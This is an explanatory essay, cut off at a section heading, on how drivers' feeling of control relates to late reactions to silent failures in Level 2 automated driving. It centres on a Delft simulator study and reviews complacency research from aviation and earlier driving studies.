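# Perceived control, complacency and delayed reactions in supervised automated driving

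## What a supervising driver has to do, and what "feeling in control" means

In supervised automated driving, a system steers the car and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and catch the system's mistakes. The driver stays responsible for what the car does. Supervised automation is Level 2 on the standards body SAE International's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself under all conditions).

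Research on people and machines has long examined whether human supervisors, such as drivers, catch an automated system's mistakes in time. More recent work examines how drivers' reactions relate to their feeling of being in control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) made this relationship more puzzling. In its simulator study of 24 drivers at Delft University of Technology, ratings of control were higher after trials in which the driver had reacted later.

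### Supervising with and without a signal

At Level 2 the person in the driver's seat is still driving. According to SAE's chart of the levels (2022), the driver "must constantly supervise" the system and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety calls for it. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the American public-education campaign PAVE, points out that this holds even when the driver's feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. Under the entry *level 2 driving automation* in an international vocabulary of transport terms, the driver's role is to "complete" the detection of objects and events and the response to them. The system may do part of this detection and response, and the driver has to do the rest without knowing in advance what that will be.

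Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers advanced Level 2 systems, drivers are always responsible and must permanently monitor their surroundings and the system. The rules now also let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council objected in the council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that drivers are still fully liable for everything the car does.

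The duty differs at Level 3, where the system drives and the human must be available to take over on request, according to *Levels of Automation*, a summary from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Several carmakers are retreating from that level. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its "eyes-off" system from the revised 7 Series while hands-free Level 2 spreads, partly because liability at Level 2 stays with the driver. In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced German approval for a Level 2 system that assists over a whole journey, including in city traffic, according to *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval* (2026) on the motoring site paultan.org. More people are therefore likely to find themselves supervising a mostly competent machine.

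That job involves two different situations. In the first, the car issues a takeover request, a signal asking the driver to resume control. The driver then has a time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment by which she must be in control. For systems that let drivers attend to something else, researchers typically discuss budgets of 10 to 30 seconds, according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). The driver may be slow to respond, but she knows that she has to act and roughly when that need began.

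In the second situation, a silent failure, the automation makes an error and gives no warning. In the Delft simulator, the car followed a path that led into a motorcyclist, as if its sensors had missed him, and would have hit him unless the driver intervened. The driver again has limited time to act, but is not told that it has started or how long it will last. The aviation researcher Charles Billings wrote in 1991 that automation "should never be permitted to fail silently", a line that de Winter and colleagues quote. This advice is hard to follow in a car because a system can only warn of trouble it has detected.

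De Winter's team mention a review that counted 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from Level 3 systems, which normally issue a request when the driver needs to resume manual driving. With a request, the driver has much less to notice for herself, so reaction times from these experiments can't simply be used as estimates of reaction times to a silent failure.

### Where a reaction can be late

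Suppose the car is overtaking and starts to drift towards a motorcyclist. The driver has to be looking at the right part of the road, notice that the gap is closing, judge that the system is not going to correct it, decide to act, and move the wheel. Psychologists group the earlier steps under "situation awareness", which means perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and predicting what comes next. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who sees that a sports car's wheels are turned, realises that the car might pull out, and anticipates having to brake.

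A delay at any of these steps produces a late response. The driver may have been looking at his phone, may have been watching the road but missed a slight drift, or may have seen the drift and assumed that the system would correct it, as it had every time before. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes a study in which reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but people still failed to prevent a crash with an object in their path. Watching the road evidently does not ensure that drivers correctly judge whether to act. The paper concludes that the engagement that matters is cognitive.

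Deciding can take time too. A driver who has understood the danger may wait because she thinks there is room to spare, or to see whether the car will handle it. The movement itself may also be slow. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people braked later in an emergency when cruise control had been managing their speed than when they had been managing it themselves. They suspect that the drivers were less physically prepared to act and that switching tasks slowed them down. Some delay is unavoidable. The newsletter post *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* stresses that people need time to sense, process and react, and that a safe system has to leave them that time.

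Complacency, meaning monitoring less than the task requires because the automation seems to be working well, fits some of these delays much better than others. It fits the driver with the phone but not the one who watches closely and chooses to wait, even though both may touch the wheel at the same moment.

We cannot tell these drivers apart from a single reaction time. George and colleagues measured reaction time from the start of the automation's faulty steering manoeuvre to the driver's first detectable response. This is a sensible definition that covers all five steps, but it also includes the first moments of the manoeuvre, when the car has barely left its line and even an attentive driver would have little to see.

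### Sharing the wheel and trading it

What "moving the wheel" involves depends on how the car divides the steering between driver and computer. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished sharing control from trading it in 1978, and de Winter and colleagues still use the distinction. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

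In haptic shared control, the human and the automation both exert forces on one control, such as a steering wheel, whose position remains the direct input to the vehicle (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011, *Haptic shared control*). A common example is a lane-keeping system that applies a light torque to the wheel. If the car drifts to the right on a motorway, the driver feels the wheel pull gently to the left. He can let it turn, help it turn, or hold it where it is because he is making room for a lorry, and the system stays on in each case.

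One way to build this is with a virtual spring. The motor acts like a spring pulling the steering wheel toward the angle the automation has computed, so the pull increases as the driver steers further from that angle. A stiffer spring holds the car closer to the computed path but is harder to overpower when that path is wrong. Abbink and colleagues point out that as long as the designer keeps the forces below what a person can produce, the driver can always overpower them.

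In traded control, either the driver or the automation steers, and authority passes between them. Suppose a car is centring itself in its lane when the driver spots a pothole. She turns the wheel firmly, the automation stops steering, and she steers alone for a few seconds until she hands the task back or the system resumes it. Before she intervened, she may have felt nothing through the wheel to indicate what the system was about to do.

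The same car can combine shared and traded control. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who uses haptic steering guidance together with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead. The driver shares control of the steering with the car and trades control of the speed. "Control of the car" can therefore mean something different for each task, which is one reason why asking how much control a driver feels is less simple than it looks.

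### Four things people call control

*Actual control* is what the driver can do to change the car's path. It has two parts, which George and colleagues call authority and ability. Authority means that the driver's input overrides the automation's. Ability means that the driver has enough time, attention and road left to change the outcome.

*Perceived control* is the driver's judgement of how far he can determine what the car does. It can be high while actual control is low. For example, a driver may be certain that he can grab the wheel if anything goes wrong, but even if the steering works, he has too little time to react when a motorcyclist is half a second away. Perceived control can also be lower than actual control, as when a nervous first-time user doesn't realise that a slight turn of the wheel would switch the system off.

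*Trust in automation* is the belief that the system will do its job, which is different from feeling in control. A train passenger may trust the train completely without having or feeling any control over it. A driver gripping the wheel while trying out an unfamiliar system may feel entirely in control but hardly trust the car. Trust and feeling in control are easy to confuse because both can make a person relax. A driver may leave the car alone because she thinks it will work properly, or because she thinks she can always step in when it doesn't.

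*Sense of agency* is the experience of causing an action and, through it, some effect in the world. Wen and colleagues report that the mere presence of another person or a robot as a partner weakens people's sense of agency over events, even when they have full control. Sense of agency can even rise as actual control falls. Wen's group built a computer game in which players moved a dot towards a goal, with a delay that made the task very hard. When the computer ignored the players' wrong commands, they had less influence over the dot, but they did better and felt more agency than when it carried out every command. Another group replicated the result with players who knew about the help. Wen and colleagues favour the explanation that in difficult tasks people judge agency largely by whether they reached their goal, and much less by whether each movement matched what they did.

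Perceived control and agency are the hardest pair to separate in practice. Perceived control concerns what a driver could do, while agency concerns what the driver did. Wen and colleagues describe a typical agency question as asking how much control a person felt over an object's motion. The Delft drivers answered nearly the same question when they rated, from 1 to 10, the statement "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". A high rating might mean "I could have overruled the car at any time" or "I was the one who got us past that motorcyclist". The Delft questionnaire had separate items for trust, safety and responsibility, but none that distinguished these two meanings.

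### Two opposite predictions

Should a driver who feels in control react sooner or later? There is a reasonable case for each.

On the first view, drivers who feel in control are more engaged. Wen and colleagues report from laboratory research that people efficiently monitor events they control and pay much less attention to events they don't. They infer that a driver with a sense of agency over the car will notice changes in its behaviour and surroundings sooner. George and colleagues similarly predicted that higher ratings of control would go with shorter reaction times.

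On the second view, drivers who feel in control also feel safe. They are confident that they can put things right, so they see less reason to watch closely or to act at the first sign of trouble, and they react late. This view applies the theory of complacency to drivers' confidence in themselves as well as in the machine. The Delft result is in the direction this view predicts, but it does not show that the view is correct.

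The result is a regression slope, which is how much a line fitted to the data rises or falls for each one-unit step along the horizontal axis. If ratings of control went up by half a point for every extra second of reaction time, the slope would be +0.5 points per second. A negative slope would mean that ratings fell as reactions got later, and zero would mean no straight-line relation. The Delft model also included other measures of driving and the type of steering control, so its slope describes how ratings differed after later reactions with those other things held equal. Each driver had a separate baseline in the model, which removes much of the difference between generous and harsh raters, but not necessarily all of it. If generous raters also tend to react slowly, some of that difference can still affect the slope. These adjustments don't show whether the feeling of control or the late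 reaction came first. Feeling in control may have made drivers late, or being late may have led to a dramatic rescue that made them feel in control. Drivers gave their ratings after each trial, but they may have been reporting a feeling they had from the first bend. It is also possible that neither caused the other, and that an error that developed gently both gave drivers less reason to hurry and left them feeling in control.

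## The Delft experiment that linked later reactions to a stronger feeling of control

George and colleagues at Delft wanted to measure "meaningful human control", the principle that people should keep control of automated systems, and responsibility for them, even when the systems act on their own. They did not set out to study slow reactions. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from political debates over military robots, according to TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control over automated driving systems*, which describes a university project that applied the idea to cars.

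### Measuring meaningful human control

The principle has two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. The tracing condition requires that we can trace responsibility for that behaviour to at least one human. A car that steers towards a motorcyclist fails the tracking condition, because its driver has strong reasons to avoid hitting him. It may also fail the tracing condition if the driver had no real chance to prevent the crash and nobody else can be held responsible.

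*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), the doctoral dissertation of one of the experiment's two lead authors, concludes that simulator recordings can capture aspects of tracking, but that we cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. A recording of a swerve doesn't show whether the driver felt it was her job to correct the car, so the experiment paired recordings of drivers' behaviour with ratings of how the drive had felt.

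For the ratings, the team drew on four properties that earlier work had derived from the principle: moral limits on where the system operates, a shared understanding between human and machine, sufficient control, and awareness of responsibility. Participants rated seven statements after each automated drive. Five covered the last three properties, and two covered safety and trust. The puzzle comes from the answers to the only statement about sufficient control.

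### The road and the motorcyclist

Between December 2023 and April 2024, the team recruited 24 people, 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, from the university's students and researchers. All had held a driving licence for at least a year, but many had little experience of automated cars. They sat in a fixed-base simulator wearing a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel with a motor that could push against their hands. Because the simulator did not move, they could see the car swerve and feel the wheel turn, but could not feel the sideways lurch that might alert a driver in a real car.

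Each drive covered about 1.4 km of rural road with one lane in each direction and took about 103 seconds. The simulator held the car at 50 km/h, and participants could not use the pedals. Nine vehicles travelled ahead at 40 km/h and five came the other way, so the car had to move into the oncoming lane repeatedly to overtake. It gained less than three metres a second on the vehicles it passed. The traffic left enough room for a driver who steered well to overtake all nine safely.

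The team removed the pedals to study steering alone. This makes the recordings easier to interpret, but participants could not brake, which many drivers would do first when their car gets close to a motorcyclist. One participant later said that being unable to change speed had reduced their sense of control.

Participants first had four practice drives, two manual and one in each automated mode. They then did one measured drive manually and eight with automation, four in each mode, for a total of 192 measured automated drives across all participants. The team randomised the order for each person. The session took 90 minutes, including about 14 minutes of measured driving.

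The automation failed silently in every drive. The car's programmed path led into one of two motorcyclists on the road. The team varied this motorcyclist's position among the other traffic so that participants could not learn where the failure would occur. But after a few drives, an attentive participant had good reason to expect another failure within the next two minutes. The team had also told participants that the automation was still in development and might make detection errors that could lead to collisions, and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

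A driver on a real road may go weeks without seeing the system make a dangerous mistake, whereas the Delft drivers were more like testers looking for a fault. Their reaction times are therefore a poor guide to how long an unsuspecting driver would take to react, although differences between drives may still be informative.

### The two steering modes as built

In both automated modes, a simple "pure pursuit" controller steered the car along a path that the team had recorded in advance. It kept aiming the car at a point a little further along the path and did not adapt to the driver.

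In haptic shared control, a driver who wanted to give the motorcyclist more room had to push against the motor, which kept pulling towards the recorded path.

In traded control, the driver took over by applying more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque to the steering wheel. On a wheel with a 20 cm radius, that takes a force of about one newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. The automation's authority then fell to zero and the driver steered alone. Once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than one second, the automation's authority gradually rose until it was complete or the driver intervened again.

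If a driver steers around the motorcyclist and then relaxes his hands too soon, the motor starts pulling the car back to the recorded path a second later, perhaps while he is still beside the motorcycle. Four participants wrote that having to readapt after abrupt takeovers reduced their sense of control.

George and colleagues stress that neither mode represents the state of the art. Their shared control did not adapt its path to the driver, and their traded control gave no audible warnings or takeover requests. They chose two simple designs that would feel different to drivers, which suited their aim of trying out a measurement method. The results may not hold for better versions of either design.

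### What counted as a reaction

Reaction time began when the automation's torque first changed faster than 0.18 newton-metres per second, which marked the start of its turn towards the motorcyclist. The two modes required different ways of detecting the driver's response.

In traded control, the team measured reaction time up to the moment the driver took authority by exceeding the 0.2 newton-metre torque threshold. In shared control the driver never takes authority from the automation, so the team measured up to the onset of "conflict", when the driver and motor push in opposite directions with torques above 0.2 newton-metres.

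This difference could affect the comparison between the modes. A driver who grips the wheel firmly resists the motor as soon as it starts to turn, perhaps before noticing any danger, and in shared control this may count as a very fast reaction. A firm grip could also cross the threshold in traded control, but drivers had less reason to keep one there, since the car steered by itself whenever they left the wheel alone. One participant described being disengaged from the wheel in traded control. Some of the advantage of shared control could therefore come from where drivers had their hands rather than from how soon they recognised the problem.

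The team also recorded the minimum time to collision between the car and the motorcyclist during the failure. A lower value means the car came closer to a collision. Most other measures covered the whole drive. Maximum steering torque, for example, is the most torque the participant applied to the steering wheel at any point in those 103 seconds, which may have been during the rescue or an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre several vehicles earlier.

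### What went with a high rating of control

George and colleagues predicted that five measures would correlate with drivers' ratings of "sufficient control". They expected drivers to feel less in control after reacting late, pushing hard, making many small steering corrections or travelling jerkily, and more in control after keeping a longer time to collision.

| Measure | Predicted direction | Slope | p |
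|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | negative | 0.238 | 0.014 |
| Maximum steering torque | negative | 0.038 | 0.666 |
| Steering reversals per second | negative | −0.178 | 0.086 |
| Jerk (abruptness of the car's motion) | negative | −0.148 | 0.083 |
| Minimum time to collision | positive | 0.033 | 0.621 |

The p value is the probability of getting a slope at least as far from zero as the observed one if the measure and the rating were unrelated. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only reaction time had a detectable relation with the rating, and its slope was positive, although the team had predicted a negative one.

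It is almost as odd that the ratings showed no clear relation to time to collision, since a driver who has just missed a motorcyclist by a fraction of a second might be expected to feel less in control than one who passed him with room to spare. Drivers who had pushed harder on the wheel didn't give clearly higher or lower ratings either. Weak relations are still possible. The 95% intervals, calculated from the slopes and p values, run from about −0.13 to 0.21 for torque and from about −0.10 to 0.16 for time to collision. A relation as strong as the one estimated for reaction time would fall just outside both.

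The team also searched the data for relations it had not predicted. In shared control, ratings of control rose with the amount of conflict between driver and motor (slope 0.39, p = 0.01) and with the time the car spent in the oncoming lane (0.35, p = 0.01). Across both modes, they fell as the car strayed further from the recorded path (−0.19, p = 0.02). The result for conflict seems at odds with comments written after the experiment, in which two participants described forces against their intentions as control being taken away from them. A driver may dislike fighting the wheel and still feel that she steered the car. But a search through many pairs of measures will turn up some relations by chance, and the team presents the relations it found as leads for later experiments.

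Participants wrote comments after finishing all the drives. These comments are a useful check on the ratings, but they cannot explain the rating of any single drive. Participants said they felt in control when they could override the car easily and always had access to the wheel, and less in control when they had to stay constantly vigilant. Two coders had to use judgement to sort the comments. They initially agreed on 38 of 57 factors and settled the rest by discussion.

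### Shared against traded control

Drivers reacted much sooner in shared control than in traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations (slope = 1.33, p < 0.001). A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, and the team converted each behavioural measure to this unit before the analysis. The difference is large for behavioural research, though some of it may come from the different ways of determining when a reaction had occurred.

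Maximum torque was also lower in shared control, by 0.57 standard deviations. Drivers took over more often in shared control, but this count again depends on the definition. The team counted a takeover in shared control whenever conflict began, and in traded control whenever the driver's torque switched the automation off. The two modes showed no clear difference in the amount of conflict, the number of steering reversals, jerk or distance from the recorded path.

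George and colleagues report contradictory results for time to collision. Their results table lists a slope of −0.35 with p = 0.03 and marks the prediction as confirmed, which would mean that shared control kept drivers further from a crash, but they write in the text that the two modes did not differ significantly. Until they resolve this contradiction, the faster reactions in shared control are poor evidence that it made the drive safer.

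Participants also gave higher ratings in shared control for their control, understanding of the car, cooperation with it, feeling of safety and trust in it. The team had made no predictions about how the modes would affect ratings, so these comparisons are exploratory.

Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly between them. The hazards in every drive may partly explain this. Suryana argues that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous, and the Delft participants faced a new hazard every two minutes.

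### How much weight the slope can bear

A slope of 0.238 is small, though how small depends on the units. George and colleagues state that they standardised the behavioural measures but do not say whether they also standardised the ratings. If they did not, reacting one standard deviation later was associated with a rating about a quarter of a point higher on the scale from 1 to 10. If they did, the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. In either case, most of the variation in how much control people felt had other sources.

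It is also unclear which other measures the model included. The methods text describes one model for each rating, with all the behavioural measures and the control mode entered together. The caption of the table that reports the slope instead gives a formula with one behavioural measure at a time plus the control mode. If the methods text is right, the slope compares later and earlier reactions in drives that were alike in peak torque, closeness to a crash and everything else the team measured. If the caption is right, drives with later reactions could also have differed in those other measures, and the drivers' ratings could reflect any of those differences.

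The methods text is probably right, since the team repeats its formula when presenting the exploratory results. The paper has other inconsistencies, including the contradiction over time to collision and an exploratory relation described as positive but given a negative slope. Still, the choice of formula affects whether large corrections could explain the result, because adjusting for torque might remove part of the effect on which that explanation depends.

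A more serious worry is that the link arose by chance. The team tested 15 predicted relations between ratings and behaviour, five of them involving control. If none of the 15 existed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 54% chance of at least one p value below 0.05. The tests all use the same drivers and drives, so they are not independent and the 54% is only a rough guide.

A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance limit by the number of tests. The limit becomes 0.0033 for all 15 tests, or 0.01 for the five tests on control. The reaction-time result (p = 0.014) meets neither. The only one of the 15 predictions that came true was that drivers felt less understood by the car after drives with more conflict at the wheel (slope −0.344, p = 0.001), and that result meets even the stricter limit. Bonferroni is a severe test, particularly when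 the measures overlap, so the link between reaction time and feeling of control may still be real, but we should see it replicated before relying on it.

The team had planned to test this relation, so there is little reason to suspect that they searched the data for a striking number. But they had predicted a negative slope and found a positive one, and nobody had committed to an explanation for that beforehand. The positive slope therefore deserves about as much confidence as a good exploratory finding.

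The p value may also be somewhat too low. The model gave each driver a separate baseline but used the same slope for everyone. If a handful of participants felt much more in control after late rescues while the others felt no different, each person's eight drives would mostly reflect that person, and the 192 drives would carry less information about drivers in general than the model assumes. Even if the model is right, the slope is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.43, so the true relation could be close to zero or almost twice as strong as the estimate.

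Practice could also explain the pattern, since neither formula accounts for how many drives the participant had already done. Two participants wrote that they came to understand the modes as they grew familiar with them. Someone who has avoided four motorcyclists may feel more in control on the fifth drive and may also have learned that there is time to wait before steering. Both the rating and the reaction time would then rise over the session without either affecting the other. Randomising the order of the modes does not remove such a trend within each person's session.

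Participants rated their feeling of control after the drive, so they already knew how the encounter with the motorcyclist had ended. They were also rating the whole drive, which had nine vehicles to overtake, and the failure took up only a few seconds of it. A driver might have given an 8 because the other manoeuvres went smoothly. George and colleagues acknowledge that a single statement leaves out things that control depends on, such as awareness of the surroundings and workload. They could have been more certain of what the drivers were rating if they had asked several questions about the failure alone.

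The team treats the results as preliminary evidence for its measurement method, not as general findings about drivers and automation. It also notes that its young, academic sample and the lower sense of risk in a simulator limit how far the results generalise.

### How the authors explain it

George and colleagues suggest that the size of the correction may explain the result. A driver who reacts late has to make a larger movement of the wheel than one who reacts early, and the larger movement may feel more like being in control. They suggest that future work examine two effects that psychologists use to study the sense of agency, neither of which they measured. In sensory attenuation, people perceive their own actions as weaker than they are, so a small, early movement of the wheel might feel like hardly doing anything. In intentional binding, people perceive the time between their action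 and its result as shorter than it was.

The other explanation the researchers consider is that drivers who felt strongly in control became complacent, and so less vigilant and slower to react. They doubt this because reactions should then have been slower in the mode that made people feel more in control, but shared control had both the higher ratings and the faster reactions. However, this objection relies on a difference between the two modes, while the slope they are trying to explain was found across drives within the same mode.

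## The case that feeling in control makes drivers complacent

George and colleagues give complacency only a few sentences before arguing against it. A defender of the idea could make a stronger case.

Suppose a woman starts using supervised automation on her commute. In the first week she watches everything it does. Little goes wrong, and she corrects the few small errors with a nudge of the wheel. She reasonably concludes that she can catch any mistake the car makes. Close watching is tiring, and someone who believes she can fix any error within two seconds has little reason to look for one every half second. She starts checking less often, so when the car makes a serious mistake, she notices it later.

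How late she notices a mistake depends on how often she checks. If a mistake can begin at any moment and she only notices it at her next check, the average delay is half the time between checks. A driver who checks every second notices it half a second late on average, and one who checks every four seconds notices it two seconds late. At 50 km/h, the speed of the Delft car, the car travels about 21 metres further in the extra second and a half.

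A driver may never find out that she has become slower. If she recovers in time, a late rescue is another mistake she caught, and it can make her more confident. This would produce the Delft pattern, because on drives when a participant felt surer of himself, he would check less, steer later, still get past the motorcyclist and then give a high rating. The faster reactions under shared control do not rule this out, since that mode could have sped up everyone's reactions by keeping their hands on the wheel.

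The argument depends on drivers believing they can catch the automation's failures. Most research on complacency concerns a different belief, that the automation won't fail, and findings about one belief may not hold for the other.

### An idea from the cockpit

Safety researchers first worried about complacency in pilots. In a 1976 coding manual for the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, Charles Billings and his colleagues defined it as self-satisfaction that may make someone less vigilant because of an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Prinzel's 2002 NASA report, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes this definition alongside Earl Wiener's from 1981, which includes the phrase "a low index of suspicion". The term "self-satisfaction" suggests confidence in oneself, but the unjustified assumption in the 1976 definition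 is about the machine.

Prinzel's main example is a crash at Detroit in August 1987. A Northwest airliner took off without its flaps and slats extended, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed, and 154 people died. US investigators attributed the accident to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. They cited the take-off warning system as a contributing factor because it was not working and did not alert the crew. Prinzel describes the pilots as relying complacently on automation. One could also describe the crash as a silent failure, which places the fault with the warning system because the crew had no sign that it was not working.

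Early experiments did not clearly produce complacency. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, some with an automated aid that advised them on possible collisions. The aid failed twice. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, which would be unexpected if they had been steadily losing interest.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) suspected that the session had been too short and the job too simple. Pilots who report complacency are usually doing several things at once. So in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, they gave 40 people three jobs in a PC flight simulation: steering by hand to stay on a target, managing the fuel, and monitoring an automated system that was meant to deal with malfunctions. The system dealt with 87.5% of malfunctions throughout for some participants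 and 56.25% for others. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had stayed equally reliable throughout were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation had varied in reliability. Prinzel recounts that people monitored about as badly when the automation missed seven of sixteen malfunctions as when it missed two. Well-founded confidence in the machine is a poor explanation for this, since the less reliable automation missed almost half of the malfunctions. It looks more like people settling into a routine. A later experiment by the same researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, and people still missed the failures, so the task's earlier position off to one side doesn't fully explain the misses.

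Parasuraman and colleagues also ran a version in which watching the automation was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

The Delft drivers were much closer to that second version. They had no phone to check or fuel to manage, they wore noise-cancelling headphones, and their drives were short, with questionnaires in between. The automation was consistent, failing once in every drive, but in the flight simulation consistency dulled people's monitoring only when they had other work to do. The founding experiments therefore give little reason to expect complacency in the Delft simulator, and more reason to expect it in a real car, where a phone, a passenger or the trip itself can compete for the driver's attention.

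### The driving studies behind the suggestion

George and colleagues cite two driving studies as earlier evidence that complacency makes people react late. Neither measured perceived control.

In *Fully Automated Driving*, Payre and colleagues (2016) had 69 drivers practise in a simulated car that needed no supervision, half with simple practice and half with more elaborate practice. The drivers later had to take back manual control in an emergency. Among those with simple practice, drivers who trusted the car more took longer to react. The researchers found no such correlation in the other group.

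This gives some support to the idea that relaxed drivers react late, but the groups were small. With about 35 drivers in each, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.33 would not have been statistically significant, so elaborate practice may have weakened the link without removing it. The comparison is also between different people, so drivers who trust readily may differ from wary ones in age, driving experience or general caution.

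A follow-up with 113 drivers makes the effect of practice more believable. In his doctoral thesis, *Conduite complètement automatisée*, Payre (2015) compared a short practice session with a fuller course that included an explanatory text, a demonstration video and more practice. Drivers who took the fuller course responded sooner in an emergency and used the pedals more accurately, and the course also helped to curb excessive trust. Drivers responded more slowly when they were doing something unrelated to driving. Drivers who trust the system evidently don't always respond late. What they know about the system and what else they are doing when they have to take over seem to matter.

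These results are also difficult to apply to the Delft drivers because Payre's car did not require monitoring. A driver who trusted it and relaxed was using it as intended and was not complacent.

The other study used data from real roads. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, analysed reports that companies testing automated cars in California had to file with the state for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave precise reaction times, measured from when the car alerted the test driver to a failure until the driver took manual control. These times averaged 0.83 seconds.

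Reaction times rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles, with a correlation of 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.161 for Google. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust, but they did not measure trust. They also did not know how far each driver had travelled, since the mileage was the company's running total. A company may have hired new drivers or moved its tests to different roads as the miles added up. Even if trust is the right explanation, squaring the correlations shows that mileage accounts for only 1 to 3% of the variation in reaction time.

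A bigger problem is that the reaction times were measured from the car's alert. Complacency is supposed to delay noticing a failure, but here the car had already detected it before timing began. The drivers also took over without an alert, which is much closer to catching a silent failure, but those takeovers have no reaction times under this method. Google reported 69 of them that it considered necessary for safety, and its simulations suggested that 13 had prevented a collision. Because the drivers were trained testers told to take over whenever they felt it necessary, these interventions are good evidence that attentive people can catch silent errors but poor evidence about people who have stopped paying attention.

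Dixit and colleagues also found that in months when the cars handed back control more often per mile, drivers took over of their own accord more often (a correlation of 0.73). They infer that drivers who had seen more failures trusted the car less. They may well be right, but a month of bad weather or buggy software would raise both numbers without changing how much drivers trusted the car.

### Trust in the car and confidence in oneself

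The evidence that trust affects where drivers look is better. Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, screened 90 people and invited the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting to a motorway simulator. The trusting group spent less time watching the road and more time on activities such as games and reading. Trust rose in both groups over the session, even though it included two critical situations. Drivers could not take over manually, so the experiment provides no evidence about reaction times. The groups also differed in gender as well as trust. Men made up 14 of the 20 trusting drivers and 6 of the 20 distrustful ones.

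An experiment that Manchon and colleagues cite avoids some of these problems by changing people's trust instead of selecting for it. Forty drivers received introductory information about a Level 3 car. The information promoted trust in one group and lowered it in the other. The drivers then took a 17-minute highway drive while doing another task. When they had to take over to avoid a collision, the higher-trust group took 1.15 seconds longer on average. Six drivers in that group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. The higher-trust group had also spent less time looking at the road or the instruments.

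This experiment is the best evidence that a belief can delay drivers' reactions, because the experimenters changed the belief and drivers then reacted later. It also measured an intermediate step that most studies leave out, and found that drivers who heard good things about the car looked at the road less. But the information was about the car's abilities, and Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away until the car prompts them to take over. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what happens when a Level 2 driver becomes more confident in his own ability to step in.

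Confidence in oneself may not work the same way. Manchon and colleagues cite research by Lee and Moray in which operators tended to trust automation less when they were more confident in themselves. If drivers behave similarly, those who feel most capable of controlling the car may trust it least and watch it most closely.

Prinzel used a flight task with the same three jobs as the 1993 experiments to examine how "self-efficacy", here people's confidence in their ability to monitor a system, related to complacency. He found that this confidence reduced the potential for complacency, but it also limited how people managed their workload and increased other hazardous states of awareness, a category that includes daydreaming and fixing one's attention too narrowly.

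That runs against the simple argument that feeling capable makes people careless. A defender can distinguish two kinds of confidence. People who take pride in monitoring well have to monitor to live up to it, while people who believe they can rescue the car at the last moment have no such reason to monitor. The distinction is plausible, but the complacency explanation then needs evidence about confidence in rescuing the car, which Prinzel's study does not provide.

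Ordinary people don't necessarily separate feeling in control of a technology from trusting it. Zoellick and colleagues (2021) ran focus groups on automated buses and found that participants saw having more control over the technology as a way to trust it more, whereas theories of trust tend to treat control and trust as opposites. Consistent with the focus groups, the Delft drivers rated both trust and control higher in shared control. If being able to override a car makes people trust it, perceived control could lead to complacency by increasing trust, though none of these studies tested that whole chain.

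A 2025 study from Macquarie University in Sydney bears more directly on the belief "I can catch it". In the university's account of the study, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, Downes (2025) reports that people drove about six kilometres in a simulator in automated and non-automated modes. They rated their awareness of the situation higher with automation, but travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true both for hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and for surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The researchers conclude that drivers overestimated both their awareness and their readiness to respond.

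So people can feel readier and still react more slowly, as the complacency explanation requires. But the study compared driving modes, so automation may have had two separate effects. It may have made people feel more aware, perhaps by giving them less to do, and slowed their reactions by taking them out of the driving. To support the claim that confidence causes delay, a study would need to find that, within the automated mode, the drivers who overrated themselves most were also the slowest. Such results also seem to depend heavily on which modes are compared, since the two Delft modes showed the opposite pattern.

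When cars gained anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking in a hard stop, drivers began to follow the car ahead more closely, according to a 1997 study that Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) discuss in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*. The drivers used some of the added control to keep a smaller safety margin. By analogy, a supervising driver who feels able to override the automation instantly might wait a little longer before correcting an error. But accepting a smaller margin differs from failing to monitor, since a driver can follow closely while watching the car ahead intently.

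### What happens over months and years

The commuter at the start of this section took weeks to relax, but a simulator session lasts only an hour or two. Evidence from owners is therefore important, even though it is less controlled.

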